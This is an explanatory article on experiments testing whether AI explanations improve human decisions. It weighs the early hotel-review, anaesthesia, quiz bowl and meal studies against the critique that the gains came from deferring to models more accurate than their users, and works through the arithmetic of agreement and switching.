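# Early gains from AI explanations and deference to models more accurate than their users

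## How studies measure whether an AI explanation helps

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer model recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Doctors use such models to predict which patients will return to hospital, and judges use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The models make mistakes, and many work in ways their users cannot inspect. Researchers in explainable AI try to show users why a model made each recommendation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the hope that a person will reject a bad answer when its explanation makes no sense.

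Around 2018 to 2020, several research groups reported that people made more accurate decisions when a model's advice came with an explanation. Critics replied that the models in those experiments were far more accurate than their users, so anything that made users agree with the models more often would have raised the users' scores. Judging between these interpretations requires knowing how the experiments work and what the researchers measure.

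### A single trial

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked participants to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The study used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half of them genuine and half written to order by paid workers. Participants from the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk each judged 20 reviews, one at a time. Some saw only the review. Others also saw the model's prediction, "genuine" or "deceptive", and others saw the prediction with an explanation, such as coloured words in the text. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer.

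That is a one-step trial, since the advice is on the screen from the start. In a two-step trial, the person answers first. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked people to judge from eight facts in a 1994 census record whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 trials, participants first gave their own answer. Some groups then saw the model's prediction, with or without further information about it, and chose which answer to submit if the two differed. Other groups didn't see the prediction and had to decide whether to let the model answer for them. Participants then learned whether they and the model had been right.

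The two-step design has become the usual one. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found it in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Researchers can see who changed their mind because they know what each person thought before the advice arrived. The design also alters the task somewhat, because participants have already worked through the case alone. Bansal and colleagues point out that when the advice is on the screen from the start, people may anchor on it and never reason independently.

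### Common kinds of explanation

Highlighting is the most common way to explain a model's prediction about text. Lai and Tan coloured the ten words in each review that their model weighted most heavily, and in one version they used darker shades for words with more weight. Their model was linear, meaning it adds up a fixed weight for every word, so they could read the weights directly.

More complicated models have no such list, so researchers use a second program to produce one. LIME fits a simple linear model that approximates the complicated one for cases close to the one being explained, and uses the simple model's weights as the explanation. SHAP gives each feature of the case (an age, an occupation, a word) a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction. Zhang and colleagues displayed such numbers as bars, orange for features that pointed to an income above $50,000 and blue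 for those that pointed to one below it.

An explanation can also consist of similar past examples. Lai and Tan showed some participants the two training reviews most similar to the one they were judging, one genuine and one deceptive, and left them to compare the reviews.

The last kind of explanation is a written argument, a sentence or two in favour of an answer. Bansal and colleagues used these for questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, where coloured words could hardly convey a chain of logic. One of the researchers condensed or wrote the arguments by hand, so they supported the model's answer without describing how the model had reached it. In more recent experiments, a large language model often writes the arguments.

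### Three accuracies

Three figures matter in these experiments. Unaided accuracy is the share of cases people get right with no AI help. The AI's accuracy is the share it gets right alone. Team accuracy is the share people get right in their final decisions, after seeing the AI's advice.

In an invented example, people alone get 60 of 100 cases right, the AI alone gets 85, and people who see the AI's advice get 75. People with the advice score 15 points higher than people without it but 10 points lower than the AI, so using the AI's answers directly would be more accurate. The accuracy gap is the difference between the AI's score and that of people alone, here 25 points.

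The invented team achieves augmentation, which means it is more accurate than the unaided human. It falls short of complementary performance, which some researchers call synergy, because that requires the team to be more accurate than both the human alone and the AI alone. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call the ability to complement the AI a central promise of keeping a human in the loop. Researchers disagree about which standard a study should meet.

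Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, discuss an experiment that kept the interface and the AI's accuracy, 73%, the same across different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, which is augmentation only, because the team beat people but not the AI. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, which is complementary performance, because the team beat both. Pooling 106 experiments, with and without explanations, they found that teams did 0.64 standard deviations better on average than humans alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone.

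Studies often don't report how well the AI performs alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and collected 1,955 comparisons between people with and without AI assistance. Only 171 of these included a measurement of the AI alone. Readers can check the other nine-tenths for augmentation but not for complementary performance.

The three figures also have to refer to the same cases. Experimenters rarely choose cases at random. They often include extra cases where the model is wrong or has low confidence, to see what people do with bad advice. Zhang and colleagues' full model was right on 84% of ordinary census records but 75% of those in the experiment, so participants' scores should be compared with the 75%.

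### What the explained advice is compared with

A claim that explanations "improved" decisions always means improved relative to some other group, and there are three usual candidates.

The simplest is a group with no AI. A gain over this group shows that the whole package of recommendation and explanation helped. It cannot show that the explanation did, because the participants also received an answer they had not had before. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, give a clear illustration with visual puzzles in which the person must work out a missing panel. People alone solved 24.6% of them. People who saw the AI's answer with some form of explanation did more than twice as well, which sounds like a triumph for explanation until one looks at the people who saw the bare answer. They did about as well, and the differences among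 the assisted groups, which ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%, were not statistically significant. (With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.)

In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues measured the effects of the AI's answer and its explanation separately within each trial. The 27 participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw the explanation, and could revise at each stage. Accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation, but participants' confidence in their answers rose after they read the explanation. Researchers therefore have good reason to score decisions rather than rely on asking participants whether they felt helped.

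A group that sees the AI's recommendation without an explanation is therefore a better comparison. If people who also see explanations do better than this group, the explanations made the difference, but the result doesn't show how. The explanations may have helped people spot the AI's errors, or made the AI look more competent, so that people accepted more of its answers, right or wrong.

The third possible comparison is a recommendation with a confidence score, the AI's stated probability that its recommendation is right. Zhang and colleagues gave theirs as a frequency, telling participants how many times out of 10 the model was correct on similar people. Bansal and colleagues consider this the stronger baseline, since most models can produce such a score and it tends to be lower where the model is more likely to be wrong. A score is also easy to display and quick to read, so if explanations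 don't improve accuracy more than a score does, there is little reason to use them for that purpose, though they may have other uses. The comparison is fair only if the scores match how often the model is right, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct their text model's scores before using them.

Even a gain over the confidence-score group would not show how people were using the advice, so researchers also have to look at when people followed it.

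### Agreement, switching and what they hide

The agreement rate is the share of all cases in which the final decision matches the AI's recommendation. Early papers often call this "trust", and Lai and Tan define trust this way. The switch rate is the share of cases in which the person adopts the AI's answer, out of those where they would otherwise have disagreed with it.

Zhang and colleagues regard the switch rate as a stricter measure than the agreement rate, which also counts cases where the person would have given the AI's answer anyway. According to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first answer already matches the AI's advice. The switch rate cannot be calculated from a one-step trial, which does not record that first answer.

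Neither rate, taken over all cases, shows whether people followed the AI when it was right and overrode it when it was wrong. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* with an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who agree with it two-thirds of the time. Suppose the AI is right on 8 of 12 yes-or-no loan decisions, and two people each follow 8 of its recommendations. A person who follows the 8 correct recommendations and overrides the 4 wrong ones gets all 12 decisions right, while a person who follows all 4 wrong recommendations and only 4 of the correct ones gets 4 right.

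The terms for the difference are deference and discrimination. Deference is switching to the AI's answer about equally often whether it is right or wrong. Discrimination is switching more often when it is right. The invented example from earlier can show both. Suppose the 100 cases are yes-or-no questions, and that people's first answers differ from the AI's on 35 of them. The AI is right on 30 of those and the people are right on 5. Now let two groups of participants each switch 21 times:

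| | Deferring group | Discriminating group |
|---|---|---|
| Switches where the AI is right (of 30) | 18 | 21 |
| Switches where the AI is wrong (of 5) | 3 | 0 |
| Switch rate | 60% | 60% |
| Agreement rate | 86% | 86% |
| Team accuracy | 75% | 81% |

A researcher who reported only the two rates would describe these groups as identical. But the deferring group has shown no ability to tell good advice from bad, even though it scores 15 points above the 60% people score alone. Its 3 wrong switches are examples of overreliance, which means following the AI when the AI is wrong.

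The remedy is to report responses to correct and incorrect advice separately, as Cohen and colleagues do for their visual puzzles. People who read explanations written by a language model accepted 84.2% of the AI's correct answers, and when the AI was wrong they found the right answer 16.2% of the time. People who saw probabilities instead accepted 75.8% of the correct answers and found the right answer 37.5% of the time when the AI was wrong. That looks like a shift from deferring to the AI towards telling its correct answers from its wrong ones, although the differences among the groups fell just short of statistical significance when the AI was wrong and well short when it was correct. Because the puzzles have several possible answers, participants who rejected a wrong recommendation still had to solve the puzzle themselves.

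*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally defines reliance as only the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation. It separates the loss from following recommendations too often or too seldom from the loss from failing to distinguish the cases where the person should follow them from those where they should not. A person can follow recommendations at the right overall rate and still do badly by following them in the wrong cases.

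When AI advice with explanations raised participants' accuracy in the early experiments, they may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may only have followed it more.

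## The case that explanations improved human decisions

### Decisions that a person has to make

The early experiments arose from concern about decisions that a machine should not make alone. Lai and Tan contrast these with tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, where a model that matches human ability can take over the work and save time. Speed matters less when a judge is deciding on bail, and ethical and legal concerns often rule out full automation. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges must know the limitations of tools such as COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. It also said that a COMPAS score should not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Lai and Tan took a similar view of detecting deceptive text, their own subject, because they did not think a government should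 have the authority to block information automatically.

The argument is still current. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the premise that the law can hold a human expert accountable but not an algorithm, and that the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses.

If a person must make the decision with or without an AI, the natural baseline is that person's unaided accuracy, and an AI tool succeeds if it raises people above it. *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2018) applied this standard to explanations, judging them by how much they improved the reader's performance. Earlier researchers had mostly studied how people could use explanations to improve a model, for instance by finding its faults.

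Explanations looked promising because models can find patterns that people miss. For instance, fake hotel reviews tend to be vaguer about the hotel's layout and use fewer concrete and sensory words, which few readers would think to check. Someone who sees only the verdict "deceptive" can only accept or reject it. Lai and Tan hoped that people who also saw the pattern could use it in their own judgement. In a later lecture, *Towards Human-Centered Explanations of AI Predictions*, Tan calls such tasks "discovery" and contrasts them with "emulation", in which a model learns to reproduce judgements that people already make well, such as whether a review is positive. Tan considers many high-stakes decisions to be discovery tasks.

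Lai and Tan also worried about how much of the decision would remain the person's own. They placed forms of assistance on a spectrum from full human agency to full automation. Showing someone a model's recommendation moves them towards automation, and telling them that the model is highly accurate moves them further, because it gives them good reason to copy its recommendations. Ideally, assistance would improve people's decisions with as little of this pressure as possible, and explanations seemed a possible way to do this.

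### The hotel-review experiment

Lai and Tan trained their linear model on 80% of the 1,600 hotel reviews and tested it on the other 320, where it was 87% accurate. They recruited 80 crowd workers for each condition, and nobody took part in more than one. Participants first practised on three reviews and learned the correct answers. Each then judged 20 test reviews, so five people in every condition judged each review.

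| What participants saw with each review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 51.1% |
| Heatmap (important words in darker or lighter shades), no label | 57.6% |
| The model's label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one deceptive | 69.7% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Unaided participants did no better than chance, which agrees with decades of research showing that people are bad at detecting lies. Explanations without the model's label helped only slightly. The gain was statistically significant for the heatmap and for words highlighted in a single colour, but not for the similar reviews. The colours showed which words mattered to the model but not whether they suggested a deceptive or genuine review, because that would have revealed the label. Lai and Tan suspected that even the small gain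 depended on the practice reviews. One participant noticed many highlighted uses of "my" in a deceptive practice review and looked for the same pattern in the test.

On this task, adding an explanation to the bare label raised accuracy, by 7.8 percentage points for similar reviews and 10.6 for the heatmap.

Participants who saw the label and heatmap also scored within about two points of those who saw the label and the accuracy statement. Lai and Tan found this encouraging because an explanation seemed to improve accuracy nearly as much as telling people outright that the model was good, and they thought it left people freer to make up their own minds. They concluded more broadly that people gain accuracy but lose agency when they receive a model's predictions, and that explanations may reduce this trade-off.

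### Whether participants noticed the model's errors

Participants agreed with the model's label 78.7% of the time when they also saw the heatmap, and at most about 66% of the time when they saw the label alone. That ceiling follows from the 61.9% accuracy of the label-only group, the model's 87% accuracy, and the finding that participants agreed with correct labels more often than with incorrect ones. With a heatmap that coloured words at random, the agreement rate was 73.4%, so random colouring also raised agreement, but by less than the real heatmap. Lai and Tan took the 5.3-point difference between the two heatmaps, which was statistically significant, as a sign that people could draw real information from the model's weights.

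Lai and Tan also found that people agreed with the model more often when its label was right than when it was wrong. This held in all five conditions that showed a label, including the one with a random heatmap. They concluded that people can "somewhat" tell a model's correct predictions from its incorrect ones, and that a model could therefore improve human decisions without taking them over.

The evidence for this reading was mixed even then. The difference was statistically significant in only two of the five conditions, the one with the accuracy statement and the one with the random heatmap. Lai and Tan could not rule out chance in either condition with a genuine explanation.

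In another part of the experiment, Lai and Tan told some participants that the model was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, although the labels stayed the same. On a yes-or-no question, 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, yet participants who read that figure agreed with the label more often, and scored higher, than participants who saw the label alone. When the researchers added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", the advantage largely disappeared. Lai and Tan warned that random colours, a poor accuracy figure and other details can increase trust without justifying it.

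They acknowledged that the main result might not generalize. Their participants were crowd workers, and a linear model is easier to explain than most. They also noted that machines far outperform people on this task, and that a model's performance might affect how people use explanations in other settings.

### Anaesthesiologists and low blood oxygen

Few people have practice at spotting fake reviews, but Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, worked with professionals on a task from their own job. The task was to predict hypoxaemia, a dangerous fall in the oxygen level of the blood. Monitors detect it when it happens, but anaesthesiologists cannot reliably predict it. The researchers used records of about 53,000 operations to build and test Prescience, a system that estimates the risk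 and displays the reasons, with factors that raise the risk in purple and factors that lower it in green. In one example, a high body mass index and shallow breaths raised the odds and a normal pulse lowered them, giving 2.4 times the normal odds.

The case for explaining the prediction was partly practical. An anaesthesiologist can't change a patient's weight during an operation but can change the ventilator settings, so it helps to know which of the two is raising the risk. In an announcement about the system, the University of Washington (2018) argued that knowing the reasons enables doctors to make better treatment decisions. Su-In Lee, the project's senior researcher, recalled in a University of Washington news item that anaesthesiologists had told the team they were "not really satisfied with just a prediction".

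In the experiment, five practising anaesthesiologists watched replays of recorded operations and rated the risk of hypoxaemia relative to normal. Before the operation began, they predicted for 198 cases whether hypoxaemia would occur at any point. For 523 others, they predicted whether it would occur in the next five minutes. Each had Prescience's help on about half the cases, and nobody rated the same case both with and without it.

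The researchers scored these ratings by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen case with hypoxaemia receives a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen case without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With help from Prescience, the anaesthesiologists' score rose from 0.60 to 0.76 for predictions before the operation and from 0.66 to 0.78 for predictions during it. Prescience alone scored 0.83 and 0.81.

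Lundberg and colleagues estimated from this that if American anaesthesiologists now anticipate 15% of hypoxaemic events, Prescience might enable them to anticipate 30%, or about 2.4 million more a year. That is a large extrapolation from five people watching replays. The participants also only rated risks and did not choose treatments, so the experiment could not test whether giving reasons leads to better treatment.

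The study also did not test whether the explanations improved the ratings, because the anaesthesiologists saw either Prescience's risk estimate with an explanation or no estimate at all. It is still good evidence that specialists can benefit from an AI that explains its estimates.

### Quiz bowl players

Feng and Boyd-Graber's experiment partly separated advice from explanation. They used quiz bowl, a trivia game in which players hear or read a question one word at a time and may interrupt when they think they know the answer. The clues run from hard to easy. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong interruption loses five, so players must judge when a guess is worth the risk. The researchers saw quiz bowl as a natural setting for cooperation because computers can recall many facts, while people are better at chaining clues and solving wordplay.

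The computer could offer three kinds of help. It could list its ten best guesses with a score for each, show passages from its training data that supported the top guess, or highlight the words in the question that guess depended on. The researchers switched each display on or off at random for every question, which made eight combinations, including one with no help. They analysed 1,983 answers from 30 quiz bowl enthusiasts, who competed against one another, and 600 from 30 novices, who played without opponents.

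A list of guesses with scores is close to unexplained advice with a confidence score, so its effect can be compared with those of the passages and highlights. Feng and Boyd-Graber estimated these effects with a regression that controlled for each player's skill and each question's difficulty. Highlights and passages each improved accuracy for experts and novices. Experts benefited most from highlights and novices from passages, and the researchers concluded that highlighting was more useful than the list of guesses. Seeing highlights and passages together gave experts an additional benefit but not novices, perhaps because novices had too much to read at once.

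On a question about Thoreau's essay *Civil Disobedience*, three experts who saw a supporting passage all answered correctly before half of the question had appeared. The passage mentioned Thoreau's refusal to pay a poll tax and his opposition to the Mexican-American War, which were also clues in the question. No expert without the passage answered correctly until 72% of the question had appeared. The experts with the passage could compare it with the question and see for themselves that the model's guess was probably right, as supporters of explanations had hoped.

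However, the study did not cleanly separate advice from explanation. In the interface that Feng and Boyd-Graber illustrate, the panel of passages is labeled with the computer's top guess, so a player who saw only the passages could still learn the recommended answer. The researchers also reported the effects as regression coefficients, which are hard to compare with the percentages in other studies.

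The benefit depended on the player's skill. Novices with the computer's help interrupted questions at about the same point as experts, but answered less accurately. Feng and Boyd-Graber judged that novices trusted the computer too much, while experts could ignore its bad suggestions. They proposed fitting explanations to the user's skill and designing displays that also show when to doubt the computer.

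### Judging the fat content of meals

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, included all the groups needed to separate the effect of advice from the effect of explanation. Participants looked at 24 pictures of meals and judged whether fat made up at least a given percentage of each meal's nutrients. The researchers simulated the AI and set it to be right 75% of the time. Of the 102 people in the analysis, 18 had no AI, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation.

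For half the meals, the explanation was four pictures of meals that the AI treated as similar. For the other half, it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Either could expose a mistake. For example, one plate held churros with chocolate, but the four "similar" pictures showed sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, so a participant who compared the pictures had good reason to reject the AI's answer.

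People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% when they saw only its recommendation, and 74% when they also saw explanations. Most of the improvement came from the recommendation, but explanations added six percentage points, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02).

This result is less secure than its p-value suggests. The test appears to have treated all 2,016 answers as independent, although they came from 84 people, only 19 of whom saw advice without explanations. A few unusually weak participants in that group could have produced much of the gap. However, Buçinca and colleagues report getting the same main results when they repeated the experiment with an almost identical set-up.

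When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 63% of the time with explanations that showed similar pictures, but only 48% of the time with explanations that listed ingredients. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either kind. People who saw pictures therefore overrode more of the AI's errors without rejecting noticeably more of its good advice. Buçinca and colleagues do not give the corresponding figures for people who saw no explanation, so it is unclear whether even the pictures helped people catch more errors than they would have with the recommendation alone.

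Participants preferred the ingredient lists, and 65% said they trusted the AI more when it provided them. This mismatch was the paper's main point. Buçinca and colleagues wanted researchers to measure the accuracy of users' decisions, which explanations had improved, instead of relying on what users say they like or how well they can predict an AI's output.

### The strongest claim the studies support

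Bansal and colleagues, who went on to challenge this body of work, acknowledge that at first glance researchers appeared to have confirmed the value of explanations on tasks from medical diagnosis to deception detection. Supporters could argue that when an AI is more accurate than the people it advises, those people can make more accurate decisions if it explains its recommendations than if it gives the recommendations alone.

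Lai and Tan's experiment is the best evidence that explanations improved decisions, because it had 80 people in each group and found a large gain. With the heatmap, participants judged about 73 reviews in 100 correctly, compared with 62 when they saw only the label. The nutrition experiment also found a gain, with a different task and different explanations, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to hotel reviews. Explanations could improve decisions without helping people detect the AI's errors, and the evidence that they helped with that was much weaker. Bansal and colleagues observe that the AI alone was more accurate than the person and AI together in every one of these studies, but someone who had already ruled out letting the AI decide had no reason to count that against explanations.

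## The case that the gains came from agreeing with a better model

### A caveat about the hotel reviews

The critique began in January 2020 as a brief caveat in the survey of earlier research that introduced Zhang and colleagues' income-prediction experiment. They considered Lai and Tan's hotel-review study the closest to their own. In that study, the model labeled 87% of the reviews correctly, compared with 51% for unaided people. Zhang and colleagues argued that with such a wide gap, anything that displayed the model's advantage could make people more willing to accept its labels, which would improve their decisions "by default". An explanation could therefore raise accuracy without helping anyone judge whether a particular label was right.

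Lai and Tan themselves wrote that higher trust went with higher accuracy in their experiments because the model did so much better than people. In one condition, every review appeared with the same statement that the model was about 87% accurate. Participants could not use this statement to tell which labels were wrong, but it raised their accuracy more than the heatmap did.

Zhang and colleagues also observed that every form of assistance in the study had made people accept more of the model's labels, whether right or wrong. They took this as evidence that none of it helped people calibrate their trust, which means relying on the model where it is likely to be right and on themselves elsewhere. That conclusion goes somewhat further than the observation, because an explanation could make people accept more wrong labels but increase their acceptance of right ones even more.

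They thought lopsided experiments were suitable for studying how to increase trust in an AI, but not for studying calibration, because participants who simply rely on the AI more will score higher.

### Eight results in which no team beat the AI

Bansal and colleagues widened this caveat into a criticism of the field. In a paper circulated later in 2020 and published in 2021, they tabulated eight results from earlier studies. Where a study had several experiments, they chose the one in which people and the AI were closest in accuracy. This gave the human-AI teams a better chance of beating the AI alone, but no team did so in any of the eight results.

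The table below reproduces six of the eight results. It omits a second study of hotel reviews, which had similar figures (54.6% for people, 86.3% for the AI and 74.0% for the team), and the quiz bowl experiment, for which Bansal and colleagues had only a remark that the AI outperforms top trivia players, not an exact score. The last column, which is not in their table, draws on the original studies.

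| Task and measure | People alone | AI alone | Team | Did explained advice beat unexplained advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% | Yes, 72.5% against 61.9% |
| Income (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% | No |
| Loan defaults (share of the gap closed) | 0 | 1 | 0.682 | No |
| Low blood oxygen (AUC) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 | Not tested |
| Fat content of meals (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% | Yes, 74% against 68% |
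| House prices (average error, lower is better) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 | No |

Bansal and colleagues mention one possible exception outside their table, a 2005 study of book recommendations in which people working with the AI probably beat the AI alone. That study did not compare explanations with simpler information, such as the book's title or the system's rating.

### How much the explanations contributed

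The table's caption says that "explanations did improve team accuracy", although not enough for complementary performance. The figures cannot show that explanations improved accuracy, because they compare teams with people who had no AI. In two rows, the team did not see explanations. The 74.6% for hotel reviews comes from participants who saw the label and the accuracy statement. The AI would still be ahead if the table used the heatmap group's 72.5%, but the loan study is a bigger problem for the caption's claim.

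Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 732 crowd workers to estimate the chance that borrowers would default, in steps of ten percentage points. The researchers scored each estimate as 1 minus the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0. People alone averaged 0.757 and the model averaged 0.823. People who saw the model's estimate without an explanation averaged 0.802, which closes 68.2% of the gap. The table lists this as 0.682, beside 0 for people alone and 1 for the model.

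Another group in the loan study also saw which features had pushed the estimate up or down, but did not score significantly better. The best group made their own estimate first, then revised it after seeing the model's. They closed 82.1% of the gap but still did worse than the model.

Green and Chen also found some direct support for the critique. In conditions where participants more often gave exactly the model's estimate, they scored better on average. Green and Chen found the same pattern in a second task, predicting whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial. The evidence is thin because there were only a handful of conditions to compare, and for loans the relationship narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

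The house-price study tested a less direct kind of explanation. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 crowd workers to estimate the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. One group worked without a model. Four others saw predictions from a linear model that used either two or eight features of each apartment, and half of these participants could also see the weight the model put on each feature. The weights were the same for every apartment, but participants could combine them with the features on the screen to work out how the model had reached a price.

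For ten ordinary apartments, the researchers chose cases where the two models gave the same rounded price, so that only the presentation differed. All four groups made smaller errors than people without a model, but larger errors than the model. People who could see two weights were better at guessing what the model would predict, yet they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its weights. At first, the researchers found no meaningful difference in error among the four groups. A later analysis suggested that people who saw all eight weights did slightly worse than the rest, as they did again in a repeat of the experiment with 750 people and lower prices.

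For income prediction, Zhang and colleagues found that explanations had no perceivable effect on trust calibration. Schoeffer and colleagues list that study, along with Green and Chen's, among those in which explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

The caption's claim therefore holds for the first hotel-review study and the meals study, but not for the studies of income, loans or house prices. The study of low blood oxygen did not test it. Bansal and colleagues gave explanations more credit than the studies supported, but their main point, that no team in the table beat its AI, does not depend on the caption.

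### The arithmetic of switching

Simple algebra shows how much deference could raise accuracy even if people couldn't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Let *h* be people's unaided accuracy and *a* the AI's accuracy on the same cases. Assume that after seeing the advice, people either keep their own answer or adopt the AI's. The advice can then change their accuracy only in cases where either the person or the AI is right, but not both.

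Let *d₁* be the share of cases in which only the AI is right, and *d₂* the share in which only the person is right. Switching to the AI's answer gains a correct decision in the cases that make up *d₁* and loses one in those that make up *d₂*. If people switch at rate *s₁* where only the AI is right and at rate *s₂* where only they are right, then:

team accuracy = *h* + *s₁d₁* − *s₂d₂*

The cases that both get right count equally towards *h* and *a*. Subtracting one accuracy from the other removes them, which leaves *a* − *h* = *d₁* − *d₂*. When people defer, they switch at the same rate in both kinds of case. Calling that rate *s* gives:

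team accuracy = *h* + *s*(*a* − *h*)

For the deferring group in the earlier invented example, the formula gives 60 + 0.6 × 25 = 75%, which matches the group's score.

The value of deference thus depends entirely on how much more accurate the AI is than its users. In Lai and Tan's experiment, the gap was 35.9 points, so people would gain 3.6 points of accuracy if they switched to the AI's answer ten percentage points more often. The same change would add one point in the income experiment, where the gap was ten points, and nothing if people and the AI were equally accurate.

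Moderate deference would be enough to produce the hotel-review results. Participants who saw only the label would score 61.9% if they switched to the model's answer in about 30% of disagreements, and those who also saw the heatmap would score 72.5% if they switched in about 60%. An explanation that doubled people's willingness to switch would therefore produce the whole difference, even if it taught them nothing about the individual reviews.

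Rearranging the first formula separates deference from discrimination:

team accuracy = *h* + *s₂*(*a* − *h*) + (*s₁* − *s₂*)*d₁*

The term with the accuracy gap is the contribution of deference, and the last term is the contribution of discrimination. A high team score could come from either when the gap is large, but when the gap is zero, deference contributes nothing and a team can improve on the person's score only through discrimination. An experiment in which people and the AI are equally accurate is therefore a much better test of whether explanations help people recognise good advice.

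People may also judge some kinds of case better than the AI does, and moving towards its answers on those cases makes them less accurate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Their model overvalued this apartment by adding $350,000 for each bathroom without accounting for the odd layout. People who saw the model's prediction made larger errors on the apartment than people who had no model, and those who could also see the model's weights made even larger errors.

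The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted participants from the layout. In a later experiment they told some participants which apartments were unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

### Applying the arithmetic to Lai and Tan

Lai and Tan's one-step trials give no switch rates, but the researchers did report agreement rates, and on a yes-or-no question these allow a similar test. Suppose people agree with the AI at rate *r*, regardless of whether it is right. They decide correctly when they accept a right recommendation or reject a wrong one, so:

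team accuracy = *ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*)

Schoeffer and colleagues derive this formula for people who cannot distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones. They also prove that such people can never be expected to beat an AI that does better than chance.

The heatmap group agreed with the label 78.7% of the time, and the model was 87% accurate. Putting these figures into the formula gives 71.2%, while the group actually scored 72.5%. Indiscriminate agreement would thus have brought participants within 1.3 points of their real score. (The 71.2%, like the other estimates below, is a calculation from Lai and Tan's published percentages and not a result they reported.)

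The same three percentages determine how often participants followed right and wrong labels. Since 87% of the labels were right and 13% were wrong, agreement of 78.7% and accuracy of 72.5% mean that participants followed a right label in about 69.1% of all cases and a wrong one in about 9.6%. They therefore followed about 79% of the right labels and 74% of the wrong ones.

That difference is small and based on few wrong labels. The model mislabelled about 42 of the 320 test reviews, and five people in each condition judged every review, so the 74% reflects roughly 208 judgements. Chance could easily produce a five-point gap in a sample of that size. Lai and Tan likewise found no significant difference between right and wrong labels in the heatmap group.

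By a similar calculation, increased agreement could account for most of the heatmap's advantage over the bare label. With a model that is 87% accurate, each additional ten points of indiscriminate agreement raise accuracy by 7.4 points. (The figure for switching is lower, at 3.6 points, because people can switch only when they disagree with the model, which happens in about half of all cases if they are guessing.) People who saw only the label agreed with it at most about 66% of the time. Raising that to 78.7% would add about 9.3 points of the observed 10.6-point gain. If the label-only group agreed less often, the rise in agreement would account for even more of the gain.

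The test suits this experiment because unaided participants were close to guessing. People who are skilled at a task tend to agree with right recommendations more often than with wrong ones even if they ignore the AI, because their own answers are usually right. In that case, the formula could make their skill at the task look like skill at judging advice.

### The limits that agreement sets on accuracy

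The formula for indiscriminate agreement gives one expected score, but people with the same agreement rate can do much better or worse. Let *w* be the share of all cases in which they follow a wrong recommendation. They then follow a right one in *r* − *w* of cases and reject a wrong one in 1 − *a* − *w*, so their accuracy is 1 − *a* + *r* − 2*w*. For a given agreement rate and AI accuracy, their accuracy depends only on *w*.

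In the best case, people follow a wrong recommendation only after they have followed all the right ones. That makes *w* zero if *r* is no greater than *a*, and *r* − *a* otherwise. In the worst case, they follow the wrong recommendations first, so *w* is either *r* or 1 − *a*, whichever is smaller. Substituting these values gives the range that Schoeffer and colleagues also derive, where the vertical bars mean the size of a number regardless of its sign:

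lowest accuracy = |*r* + *a* − 1|

highest accuracy = 1 − |*r* − *a*|

Suppose an AI is right on 20 of 30 yes-or-no decisions and a person follows 27 of its recommendations. If all three rejected recommendations are wrong, the person gets 23 decisions right, or 76.7%. If all three are right, the person gets 17, or 56.7%. Jakubik and colleagues give a range of 43.3% to 77.7% for the same agreement rate and AI accuracy, but neither figure matches this calculation.

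At the heatmap group's agreement rate, accuracy could have been anywhere from 65.7% to 91.7%. The upper end is above the model's 87%, so these participants could have beaten the model if they had rejected enough of its wrong labels. People who saw only the label could not have beaten it, because they agreed with it at most about 66% of the time. A team has to agree with a model this accurate more than 74% of the time to have any chance of beating it, since a team that agrees less often will reject too many correct labels.

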